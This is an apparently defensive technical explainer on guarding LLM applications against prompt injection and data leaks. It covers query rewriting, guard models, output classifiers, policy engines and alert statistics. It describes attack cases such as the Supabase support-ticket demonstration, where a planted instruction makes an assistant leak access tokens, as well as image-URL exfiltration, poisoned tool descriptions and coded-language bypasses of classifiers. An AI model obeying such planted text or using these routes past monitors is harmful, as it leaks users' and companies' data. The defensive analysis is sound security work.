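The simplest is *query filtering*. A program checks each query before the database runs it and allows only approved types, such as SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. The check takes about 0.7 milliseconds. It would have stopped the change of email address, but it allows any query that only reads, including one for somebody else's data. Pedro and colleagues also mention published vulnerabilities in which attackers got past the filters in supposedly read-only database tools, so it is safer if the database account also lacks permission to change anything.

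*Query rewriting* limits which rows a query can read. Suppose that user 5 asks for her own email address, but the model writes a query that would return everyone's:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users
```

The application rewrites it before running it:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias
```

The database runs the part in brackets first, which leaves only the row for user 5, and then takes the email address from that row. The application gets the number 5 from her login, so nothing in the conversation can change it. Rewriting the query takes about 1.9 milliseconds. The rewriting is a strong defence for the retailer's customers, who should each see only their own orders. It would help much less in the employee database, where the privileged colleague is entitled to see every row.

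With *preloading*, the application puts the user's own data into the prompt before she asks anything, and the model answers from that data if it can, without a live query. This works when there isn't much data, but a long order history would make every prompt slower and more expensive to process. Preloaded data can also contain planted text. If the retailer preloads delivery notes, an instruction in the notes reaches the model without any query.

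The fourth defence is a *guard model*, a second model that reads the query results first and has no access to the database. If it finds something suspicious, the application stops before the main model receives the results. The table shows which defence addresses which attack, according to the conference paper.

| Defence | Stored instruction to give a false answer | Stored instruction to change data | User's request for other people's data |
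|---|---|---|---|
| Query filtering | No | Yes | No |
| Query rewriting | No | No | Yes |
| Preloading | No | No | Yes |
| Guard model | If it detects the instruction | If it detects the instruction | No |

The false answer gets past all three of the defences that work by fixed rules, which leaves the job board relying on a detector.

### How good the guard model is

The magazine article reports a "detection accuracy" of 99.55% for the guard on 1,120 malicious prompts, which means it missed five. Because every prompt was malicious, this figure is a detection rate, and a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

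In the conference paper, Pedro and colleagues tested the guard for false positives on 150 harmless query results written by GPT-4, and it flagged none of them. That is encouraging, but zero in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. At 2%, a retailer that checked 10,000 results a day would get 200 false alarms. Real customer notes are also messier than GPT-4's examples, and some will contain requests to ring the bell or ignore the old address, which the guard might mistake for an attack.

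The attacks in the test may have been fairly similar to one another, since a model had generated many of the 1,120 by expanding on the analysts' attacks. Pedro and colleagues had also used 60 of the analysts' attacks to choose among three designs for the guard. GPT-3.5 detected 55% of the 60 when it received only the query results. It detected 88% when it also received the user's question, and all of them when it had to write a sentence about the results before giving a verdict. GPT-4 detected 98% with only the query results and 93% with both additions, a difference of three attacks.

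The published time of 0.43 seconds per check doesn't match the paper's description of the test. Pedro and colleagues report a total of 64.15 seconds for 60 malicious prompts, which is 1.07 seconds each. Dividing the same total by 150, the number of harmless results in the other test, gives 0.43, so they may have mixed up the two counts.

Harmless results probably take longer to check. To save time, the guard first runs a small trained classifier and calls GPT-3.5 only if the classifier finds nothing. The classifier often catches a malicious row on its own, but any harmless row it passes must also go through the slower GPT-3.5 check. Without the classifier, the 60 checks took 147.30 seconds, or about 2.5 seconds each. At that speed, checking the three tool results in the coffee-machine request would add more than seven seconds, although a newer model could well be faster.

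The classifier's flags are also final, so each of its false alarms becomes a false alarm for the guard. Liu's tests showed that false alarms can be frequent on tool results.

LangShield is designed to abort the request after an alert, and the user may get an error message. On the job board, the attacker's posting would then still prevent people from seeing any jobs, which is most of what he wanted. An application that checks each row separately can leave out the suspicious posting and show the other four. In the paper's tests, checking row by row was slightly faster than checking all the rows together, and the guard still caught all 60 attacks.

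Another approach keeps the rows away from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes agents that write Python code to analyse query results. If only the code handles the rows, it treats any planted instruction as data, and no model reads it. Such an agent could list the five most recent job titles, but it couldn't summarise what the jobs involve.

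### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts databases for software developers and publishes a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that lets AI assistants work with those databases. In mid-2025, a team at General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make such an assistant act against its owner's interests.

Willison (2025) describes a demonstration in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks Cursor, an AI programming assistant, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, which an attacker submitted as a customer, contains instructions for the assistant. The assistant has full rights over the database, so it can read a private table of access tokens. It then adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, and the attacker reads them on the support page.

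Willison attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data back to the attacker. Most such attacks need several tools to supply all three, but here a single MCP server did.

The assistant writes the tokens to the company's own database, and they leave the company in a reply to a customer on the support site. A DLP monitor that checks only the developer's laptop and traffic to outside AI services would miss that reply.

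Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) emphasises that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. The company also denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, the database rules that determine which rows an account can see, but Willison writes that the assistant's access bypassed all of those rules. The two descriptions are compatible, because the rules were still in force but the assistant was using an account exempt from them, so they could not stop it from leaking a customer's tokens.

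Supabase had introduced a read-only mode, a setting that limits the assistant to a single project, and a way for developers to choose which groups of tools it may use. Read-only mode would have stopped this attack by preventing the assistant from writing the reply. However, the assistant could still read the tokens, and could leak them through a second tool that sends email or fetches web pages. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in read-only mode.

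The company also tried to make the assistant harder to fool. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, checked that even weaker models didn't fall for the attack, and experimented with classifiers. It said these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". It recommends that developers approve each tool call by hand, but warns that they will get tired of this and that part of a call may be off screen.

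Its main advice is never to connect an AI agent to production data, meaning the live database that customers depend on. Developers should use a test database or anonymised copies instead. This is good advice for someone building an application and takes little effort to follow, but it doesn't help the retailer, whose assistant has to look up real orders. The retailer would be safer giving the assistant an account that can read only the signed-in customer's orders and has no access to tokens, so that a successful injection exposes less data.

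Willison had complained that Supabase's documentation was not explicit enough about these attacks. By July 2026, Supabase's setup instructions began by telling developers to read its security best practices before connecting anything.

### Checking API responses field by field

An API response often arrives as named fields, which allows checks that are impossible on a web page or an email. The courier's reply about the coffee machine might contain the first five fields below. The last field comes from the retailer's own order table.

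| Field | Who can write it | What a strict check would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking number | Courier's system | Sixteen digits |
| Status | Courier's system | One of five fixed words |
| Delivery date | Courier's system | A valid date |
| Depot | Courier's staff | A name on the courier's list of depots |
| Driver's note | Any driver | Any text up to 500 characters |
| Delivery notes | Any customer | Any text up to 500 characters |

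A schema describes the permitted fields and their contents. The application compares each reply with the schema, rejects values that don't fit and removes unexpected fields. An instruction can't pass as a date or sixteen digits, so this check makes four of the six fields practically useless to an attacker. The check is fast and doesn't require judging what an attack looks like.

Schema validation can't tell the two notes apart because "Left with neighbour" and an instruction to email the customer list are both valid text under 500 characters. A schema can't require that the text contain no commands. A tighter length limit helps only a little, since the instruction on the job board was one short sentence.

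Some database fields accept free text even though they only need values from a fixed list. In Naik and colleagues' test, the instruction was in a column for department names, which accepted text of any length. A check against the company's real list of departments would have rejected the instruction, however it was worded. The same check works for countries, product codes and depots, but not for job descriptions, which have to be free text.

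Output from MCP tools can be harder to check because many return a single block of text with no separate fields. An application may also check successful replies carefully but pass error messages to the model without checking them, even though both come from the outside service.

### Leaving text out and recording its source

The simplest way to deal with free text is to leave it out when the task doesn't need it. A customer who asks for a delivery date needs only the status and the date, so the application can drop both notes before building the prompt. This also reduces what the model's host learns about her. If the model writes its own queries, the application can give it a view of the table without the notes column.

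Sometimes the note does matter, for example when the parcel is with a neighbour. A second model with no tools could read the note and choose from a fixed list, such as "neighbour", "safe place" or "returned to depot". The main model would receive only the choice. An instruction in the note could still cause the wrong choice, but it couldn't make the assistant send an email. Supabase recommends CaMeL, a more elaborate design on the same principle, which separates the model that handles untrusted data from the one that controls the work.

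The application should record where each remaining field came from. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) treats injection from databases as a problem of data flow and informally proposes the policy that "unsanitized data should not flow into the prompt". If the retailer applied this policy strictly to customers' notes, its assistant could never read them. A looser version would let the assistant read a note, but after that it could send email only to the address on that customer's account.

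The record has to identify who could have written the text, not just where it is stored. The delivery notes are in the retailer's own database, but any customer can write them. The record also has to stay with the text when it is reworded. In the system that combined GPT-4.1 mini with Sonnet 4, the instruction reached the second model in a summary written by the first. If a summary draws on a customer's note, the application should treat the whole summary as the customer's text. This can quickly make a whole conversation untrusted, and if the assistant then needs approval for every step, employees will start approving steps without checking them. Removing unnecessary notes before they enter the conversation keeps more conversations free of these restrictions.

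Recording sources also helps with false information that contains no instruction. Wang and colleagues tested what agents do when a planted document contradicts the database. Databricks Genie Code, which had blocked all the planted SQL, was misled in 80% of these tests, and BigQuery's agent in 84%. An injection detector may not flag a false revenue figure. If the application records that one figure came from the finance table and the other from a file a supplier uploaded, it can follow a rule about which to use. Wang and colleagues recommend making such priorities explicit instead of leaving the choice to the model.

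### Scanning what remains

After these steps, an injection detector has much less to read. In the coffee-machine example, it might have to check one driver's note instead of a full order row and the courier's whole reply. Fewer checks mean fewer false alarms and less delay, and harmless text is less likely to confuse the detector when the note is short. The detector should scan the original text of each field, before any model summarises it.

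The choice of detector matters a good deal. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models by planting instructions in the files, settings and program output they read while doing technical tasks. On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. On a harder selection, where 58.2% succeeded without any defence, existing guard models lowered the rate only to about 44%. Those guards were made to screen chat for unsafe content, so they were unlikely to recognise a command in a settings file. Stricter instructions to the main model lowered the rate to 14.3%, though some models then became worse at their ordinary work.

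Tool descriptions also need checking. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) warns that an attacker can put instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. Users normally don't see the description. The operator of a remote MCP server can also change it after a company has approved the tool, so a single review isn't enough. Column comments in a database carry a similar risk if the application adds them to the prompt with the list of tables.

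Tool descriptions are easier to protect than delivery notes because they should rarely change. The company can store a hash of each description when it approves the tool, then recompute the hash every time the application loads the description. If the two hashes differ, the application disables the tool until someone has read the new text. This check catches any edit, regardless of its wording, but doesn't show whether the original description was safe.

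## Checking answers and outgoing actions

If a planted instruction gets past the scan of a tool result, the application can still prevent harm by checking what the model produces. The same checks catch mistakes that no attacker caused.

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant how to clean her coffee machine. The answer might recommend mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, which would break the retailer's content policy. It might read normally but contain web code that runs in her browser. Or the model might call the refund tool, although she never mentioned a refund. A classifier that looks for dangerous advice would probably miss the web code and the refund, so the retailer needs a different check for each.

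### Scoring answers against a policy

A response classifier estimates whether an answer breaks a content policy. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, set out the design that many later classifiers follow. They trained one of Meta's language models to judge conversations in four steps:

1. The application gives the classifier a numbered list of categories, with a description of what each one allows and forbids. The original six were violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning.
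2. The application adds the conversation and specifies whether to judge the user's messages or the model's.
3. The classifier produces the word "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the categories involved.
4. The application takes the probability that the classifier gave to "unsafe" as a score and compares it with a threshold.

An answer that scores 0.7 would fail at a threshold of 0.5 and pass at 0.9, so choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off as it does for injection detectors.

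Because the categories are ordinary text, the retailer could add "dangerous household advice" without training a new model. Inan and colleagues prepared for such changes by training the classifier to apply only the categories it was given. They took some unsafe training examples, deleted the violated categories from the list and relabelled the examples as safe.

Inan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is acceptable, but the answer falls under criminal planning. They collected 13,997 questions with answers, and labelled 6,769 of the questions and 7,447 of the answers unsafe. At least 678 acceptable questions must therefore have received an unsafe answer, and a monitor that checked only questions would miss all of those answers. Some categories have few examples. Only 96 answers concerned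 self-harm, and about a quarter of the examples went into the test set, so the results are weak evidence about that category.

Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by having the model answer in coded language. The earlier system judged questions and answers separately. Its replacement reads each answer together with its question, which makes the code much easier to recognise. Both systems enforce what Anthropic calls a constitution, a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Ahmed and colleagues link question and answer more loosely, by passing any flag on the question to the check on the answer.

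Reading the prompt and answer together took Anthropic about 50% more computing, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A probe, which uses the model's internal activations and needs almost no extra computing, scores every exchange. Only exchanges with high scores go to a separate classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, with positive numbers indicating harm. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and a threshold of zero would let the answer through.

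In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the classifier, and the system marked 5 for refusal. The table compares the system with three earlier versions. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

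| System | Serious failures found | Live queries refused | Computing cost, against the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer judged separately | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Together, in two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Together, with a probe as the first stage | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last column compares the classifiers with one another, not with the model they protect. Anthropic estimates that the newest system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which added 23.7%.

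The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. A later implementation of the same design refused only 0.073% of live queries, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems refused even less.

The newest system failed once in 198,000 attempts, which is also too few failures to show that it is safer than the two before it. The evidence for reading question and answer together is stronger. The three systems that do this failed 8 times in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older system's rate. Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the target questions and the attackers' rewards between rounds.

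The retailer couldn't count on a refusal rate of 0.05%. Coffee customers rarely mention nerve agents but ask about cleaning products every day, so a classifier for dangerous household advice would face many more borderline cases. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which hints at this problem. The retailer can't use a probe on a rented model, but it could still have two stages, with a small classifier reading everything and a larger one reading what the small one flags.

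### Output that another program displays or runs

A response classifier looks for harmful meaning, so it can miss text that a browser or database would execute as code. The application should therefore treat the model's output as untrusted input and choose the check based on where the text is going.

The usual protection on a web page is escaping, in which the application replaces the characters that begin web code with equivalents that the browser only displays. If the assistant repeats code from the delivery notes, the customer sees some odd punctuation, but the code doesn't run. Many chat pages need bold text and lists, so the application can permit a few kinds of formatting and escape everything else.

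If the model's output is a database query, the application can filter it by type and limit it to the user's own rows, as LangShield does. If the output goes to a program that expects named fields, the application can check it against a schema and then check the values against real records. For example, looking up a discount code in the table of current codes would catch an invented code that was formatted correctly and so passed the schema check.

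Generated code is harder to check because a program can be valid and still do something nobody wanted. It helps to scan the code for known dangerous functions and compare the outside libraries it loads with an approved list. Running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords, no access to other files and a time limit, gives stronger protection. The sandbox should also control network access. OpenAI runs the small applications that ChatGPT creates in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. If the retailer's analysts had a model write code to chart last month's sales, the code would need the sales figures but no internet connection.

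### Links and images that carry data out

A web address can carry information to a site as well as locate a page. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search service that is useful to the user but also discloses to the service that she lives in London.

In the image leaks that Rehberger found, a planted instruction makes the model put private data into an image's address, and the browser sends the data out when it fetches the image. A link can leak data the same way, but only if the user clicks it. The visible answer may look entirely ordinary. In tests of automatic link previews, *Silent Egress* (2026) found that checks on the answer's text missed 95% of the successful leaks.

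In July 2025, Microsoft said it prefers fixed rules for these checks because a detector only makes an attack less likely to succeed. A rule such as "never load an image from an unknown server" still holds when the detector misses an injection and the model follows it. After Rehberger reported that an image could carry data out of one of Microsoft's products, the company blocked that route and then also blocked certain untrusted links.

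The retailer could load images only from its own photo server. A safer option would be to have the model supply a product number and let ordinary code build the image's address, because the model then couldn't put a customer's details in the address.

A general assistant that browses the web can't work from such a short list. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons a longer list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other sites, so a request that starts at a trusted address can end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

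OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate program crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds, with no access to anyone's conversations. Before ChatGPT automatically fetches an address, the application looks for it in that record. If the address isn't there, the application has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning; otherwise the fetch goes ahead. An address with a customer's order number at the end would almost certainly fail this check, because it wouldn't have appeared on the public web before her conversation.

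This check will also stop harmless addresses, such as a page published a few minutes ago. If site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to them. OpenAI can show the user what information the link would send. This is more useful than a general warning because the user can judge, for example, whether a car dealer should know that she lives in London. The check covers only data in the address, so a page that passes may still contain false information or planted instructions.

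People who handle very sensitive material can switch off most of these routes. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) announced such a setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It can't show images in ordinary answers. Deep Research and Agent Mode, which search and act over many steps, are turned off, and generated code can't connect to the internet.

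OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes the setting's limits. An instruction planted in an uploaded file can still reach the model and produce a wrong answer, and the setting doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them against allowing any action that writes where an outsider might see the result. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, though it can still supply the data that another action leaks.

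For a lawyer working on a merger, these restrictions are probably worth the slower research. The retailer's support assistant doesn't need the open web, so the retailer can get much of the same protection by not giving it a browsing tool.

### Deciding which tool calls may run

A tool call that issues a refund to someone who never asked for one could pass every check described so far, because it contains no offensive text, code or links. The application needs a rule about the action itself.

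Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance published in September 2026 by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the security training organisation SANS Institute, and three AWS specialists. They recommend checking tool calls with a policy engine, a program that sits outside the model because prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden". The engine judges each call by what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. They say the most critical pattern in agent security is "default-deny", in which the engine refuses any call that no rule permits.

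AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one such engine. The engine sits between the agent and its tools, and administrators write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language. Each rule either permits or forbids calls. If both kinds apply to the same call, the engine blocks it, regardless of the order of the rules.

Suppose the retailer permits order lookups for the signed-in customer, emails to the address on her account, and refunds below $500, but forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The two refund rules are AWS's examples.

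| Tool call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the signed-in customer's order | Allow | A rule permits it |
| Look up someone else's order | Refuse | No rule permits it |
| Email the customer list to an unknown address | Refuse | No rule permits it |
| Refund $40 on last week's order | Allow | A rule permits it |
| Refund $40 on an order from last year | Refuse | The 90-day rule overrides the permission |
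| Delete an order | Refuse | No rule permits it |

The reliability of each decision depends on where its facts come from. The engine can take the customer's identity from her login, as query rewriting does. The model supplies the refund amount, but that is safe enough because the tool will pay that same amount. In AWS's example, the model also supplies the order date, so a wrong date, whether from a mistake or an injection, could make an old order pass the 90-day rule. The retailer should have its own code look up the date.

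Rules can also contain mistakes. In another AWS example, a company offers bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items would now get the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. A tool for analysing Cedar rules can compare the two versions and show that the new one permits more. AWS sells the service built around Cedar, so it has a reason to emphasise this advantage, though the SANS guidance also names a competing engine, Open Policy Agent.

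The engine can also hide tools. When the agent requests a list of tools, AWS's version leaves out any that the rules would always block. The model never receives their descriptions, so it has fewer tools to misuse and less text to process.

Even perfect rules can't determine what the customer asked for. They would allow the $40 refund on last week's order whether she requested it or text in a delivery note prompted it. A second model could compare each call with the conversation, but it would have the same weaknesses as the judges that look for injections. Some of the danger comes from combinations of calls, and Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends assessing sequences of tool calls and blocking the risky ones. For small refunds, the retailer might accept the remaining risk and limit the number per account, but larger refunds need a person's approval.

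### When a person must approve

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* leaves the final decision to a person when an agent's action would change valuable live data, start a financial transaction or send sensitive information outside the organisation. According to Help Net Security, the SANS guidance sends high-impact actions to a person whatever the system's confidence score, and lets an action run unattended only if its impact is low and confidence is high.

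Like Supabase, AWS warns against asking people to approve everything. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day with three tool calls each. Approving all 6,000 calls at ten seconds apiece would take almost 17 hours. If 20 of those calls are large refunds, an employee could review only those, spend three minutes on each, and finish in an hour.

The approver also needs the authority to approve the action. The customer can confirm that she wants an email sent to her own address, but an employee has to approve her refund because the money is the shop's. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, amount and message, copied by the application from the tool call, because a summary written by the model could be wrong in the same way as the call.

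Some products make approval a step in the user's task. Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it herself, so she has a reason to read it first. This is less tiring than repeated pop-up questions, though a busy person can still send a draft unread. For rarer actions, Microsoft advises granting a permission only when the agent needs it and removing it after each use. An employee's approval of one refund would then not cover the next.

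AWS suggests relaxing these controls one type of action at a time. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and how it turned out. If employees have approved several hundred refunds below $100 and regretted almost none, the retailer could let the agent issue them without prior approval and review them afterwards. The record is weaker evidence if employees were approving by reflex, so it helps to have someone recheck a sample. AWS also expects some limits to stay permanently, because certain mistakes would be too serious, however rarely they happened.

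Waiting for approval can make an ongoing problem worse. The SANS guidance recommends automatic circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it exceeds a set limit. The full response also withdraws the agent's credentials, blocks its outgoing traffic and restricts its access to data. AWS's *Agentic security* also separates behaviour that software should contain at once from behaviour that needs human judgement. The retailer could let software stop refunds for an hour, since that is easy to undo, but closing a customer's account over suspected fraud is better left to a person.

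### Holding an answer or checking it as it streams

Models generate answers one token at a time, and most chat pages show each word as it arrives. The application can hold the whole answer until a classifier has checked it, or check it in pieces as it streams.

Suppose the answer about cleaning the coffee machine is 300 tokens long and the model writes 50 tokens a second. Checking the whole answer takes 0.4 seconds, and checking each batch of 25 tokens along with everything before it takes 0.1 seconds. The dangerous advice is in tokens 141 to 150, so it falls in the sixth batch, which the model finishes after three seconds.

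| Method | First words appear | A safe answer is complete | Already on screen when the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | After 6.4 seconds | After 6.4 seconds | Nothing |
| Hold each batch until it passes | After 0.6 seconds | After 6.1 seconds | 125 tokens, without the advice |
| Show each token at once and check alongside | Almost immediately | After 6 seconds | 155 tokens, including the advice |

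Holding each batch is the best compromise in this example. It works less well if the dangerous advice is split across two batches, because the first half may pass the check and appear before the second half makes the danger recognisable. With the third method, the page can remove the advice if it fails the check, but the customer may already have read it.

A check on a partial answer also has less text to judge. An opening such as "Some people mix these two products" could lead to a warning or to a recipe. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) addresses this with 29,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels on individual tokens, so that a monitor can learn to judge each token as the model produces it. Cunningham and colleagues had labels only for whole exchanges, so they designed the training to let the probe score a harmless opening as harmless even if the answer later turned dangerous.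 They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a monitor called StreamGuard to forecast how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. During training, a model completes the same partial answer many times, and the harmfulness of the completions determines the target score. If three in ten completions of the cleaning advice were dangerous and the rest were safe, the target would be about 0.3. StreamGuard reached an F1 of 81.9 out of 100 on streamed answers, a small gain over the 80.4 of a competing monitor of the same size. However, a monitor that stops answers early based on a forecast will sometimes stop one that was about to give a warning.

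Published results for streaming checks can overstate how well the checks work in practice. In their tests on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even at the last sentence, when nearly all of it would already have been on screen. They acknowledge that this method may understate how often attacks succeed.

The retailer loses little by holding short answers until they are checked. A 60-token reply about a delivery takes 1.2 seconds to write, and a check would add perhaps a few tenths of a second. Streaming matters more for long explanations, because six seconds of blank screen might make a customer think the page had failed.

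The application should check images and links before displaying them, even if it streams the rest of the answer. When the browser requests an image, it sends any data contained in the image's address, so removing the image afterwards doesn't undo the leak. The application should also hold each tool call until the model has finished writing it, because an important detail, such as the amount of a refund, may come last.

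## Combining attack alerts with data-loss alerts

A company that runs both an attack monitor and a DLP tool will often get an alert from only one of them. Sometimes the other has missed something, and sometimes there was nothing for it to find.

### Four cases

| Case | Attack monitor | DLP monitor |
|---|---|---|
| An employee pastes a customer list into a chatbot | Finds nothing, because a list of names contains no instruction | Can recognise the names and account numbers |
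| A planted instruction makes an assistant give a false answer | Can flag the instruction when the application retrieves it | Finds nothing, because the false answer contains no sensitive data |
| A planted instruction makes an agent copy credentials to an outsider | Can flag the instruction when the agent reads it | Can recognise the credentials on their way out |
| An agent rewords a secret in a reply to the wrong colleague | Finds nothing, because nobody planted an instruction | May find nothing, because the wording has changed |

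The customer list and the false answer are the best reasons to run both monitors, because only one monitor can catch each of them.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a software project and can read the project's files and post public comments. An attacker submits a bug report that asks the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents. An attack monitor could catch the request when the agent opens the report. If it doesn't, a DLP monitor could still catch the passwords in the comment, since many credentials have a fixed format. But the DLP monitor must cover the route the data takes. In the Supabase demonstration, the tokens left through a support page that a laptop-based DLP tool wouldn't have checked.

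A reworded secret is harder to detect. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One from Priya previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who asks about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent might use Priya's email to answer him. Marco's question isn't an attack, and a phrase such as "sales rose by about a tenth" wouldn't match a pattern for sensitive data. A classifier trained on financial results might flag the reply, but unless it knew who was allowed to see the figures, it would probably flag the same sentence in a reply to Priya.

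### A worked example

This example uses the weekly volume of a typical organisation in Netskope's data, 4,731 prompts. All the other figures are assumed. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an attack, or about 25 a year, and an attack detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. This accuracy is about as good as the best result from Jacob and colleagues, and many detectors do worse on unfamiliar text.

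The detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, depends on the attack rate *a*, the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *a* × *d* / (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

With these figures, the probability that a flagged prompt is an attack is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or 0.94%. The detector flags about 47 harmless prompts a week and catches an attack about once every two weeks.

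Now suppose the company adds a DLP detector that fires on 60% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts. "Harmless" here means only that a prompt contains no attack, so some of those prompts may contain a real leak. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the company can multiply their rates:

- **Both must fire:** detection is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and the false-positive rate is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.
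- **Either is enough:** detection is 1 − (0.05 × 0.40) = 0.98, and the false-positive rate is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 0.0595.

| Rule | Attacks detected | False alerts a week | Precision | Attacks missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detector alone | 95% | 47 | 0.9% | 1.2 |
| DLP detector alone | 60% | 237 | 0.1% | 9.8 |
| Both must fire | 57% | 2.4 | 10.2% | 10.6 |
| Either is enough | 98% | 281 | 0.2% | 0.5 |

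Requiring both an attack alert and a data-loss alert removes 95% of the attack detector's false alerts, but nine in ten of the remaining alerts are still false, and the company misses about nine more attacks a year. Accepting either alert adds 234 false alerts a week and catches less than one extra attack a year.

The 43% of attacks that the stricter rule misses aren't a random sample. Requiring both alerts would miss every attack that only falsifies an answer, because DLP can't fire on those.

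### When the errors overlap

Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions. A long document gives both detectors more chances to fire than a short question does. Some documents are also likely to set off both, such as a security report that quotes an attack next to a sample password.

If both detectors must fire, the false-positive rate is the attack detector's rate multiplied by the share of its false alerts on which DLP also fires. If either detector is enough, the false-positive rate is the sum of the two detectors' rates minus the rate at which both fire falsely. In the table, detection stays at 57% when both are required.

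| Share of the attack detector's false alerts on which DLP also fires | False alerts a week, both required | Precision, both required | False alerts a week, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 2.4 | 10.2% | 281 |
| 30% | 14 | 1.9% | 270 |
| 100% | 47 | 0.6% | 237 |

If the two detectors' false alarms overlap completely, requiring both detectors to alert removes no false alerts and still misses some attacks that the attack detector alone would catch, so precision is lower than with the attack detector alone. Even a correlation of 0.1 between their false alarms (1 would be a perfect match) would raise the number of false alerts from 2.4 to nearly 13.

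Overlap between the alerts matters much less for catching attacks, because the attack detector misses so few of them. Whatever the overlap, requiring both alerts catches between 55% and 60% of attacks, and accepting either alert catches between 95% and 100%.

A company can measure the overlap by running both detectors for four weeks without blocking anything. The attack detector should produce about 189 false alerts in that time. If the errors are independent, DLP will also flag nine or ten of those prompts. If it flags fifty or sixty, the company shouldn't rely on the multiplied rates.

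### When to block, alert or raise the priority

Blocking requests is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes by interrupting harmless ones. In the example with independent errors, the attack detector alone raises 105 false alerts for each correct one, so blocking on its alerts is worthwhile only if a successful attack would do more than 105 times the harm of interrupting a harmless request. When both detectors fire, the ratio falls to about 9.

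The choice between blocking an action, sending an alert and only recording it depends at least as much on what the agent is about to do as on the detector's score. If an agent is about to email a password file to a stranger, a block is easily justified at either ratio. Blocking a summary of a public web page may not be worth 105 interruptions, so an alert or a record would be enough.

DLP alone raises 833 false alerts for each correct one only when the company uses it to look for attacks. When it finds 500 customers' account numbers in a prompt to an outside chatbot, it has found a leak, and the company can block the prompt or mask the numbers without waiting for an attack alert. Requiring both alerts would let the pasted customer list through, just as it would let through the false answer.

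When attack alerts don't justify a block, a security team can use DLP to decide which ones to read first. DLP fires on 60% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts, so a DLP alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 12. The chance that an attack alert is correct rises from 0.94% to 10.2% if DLP also fires and falls to 0.4% if it doesn't. At five minutes per alert, the team could check the week's double alerts in about 13 minutes and spend the rest of four hours on the others. It would still catch 95% of attacks if it checked all the others.

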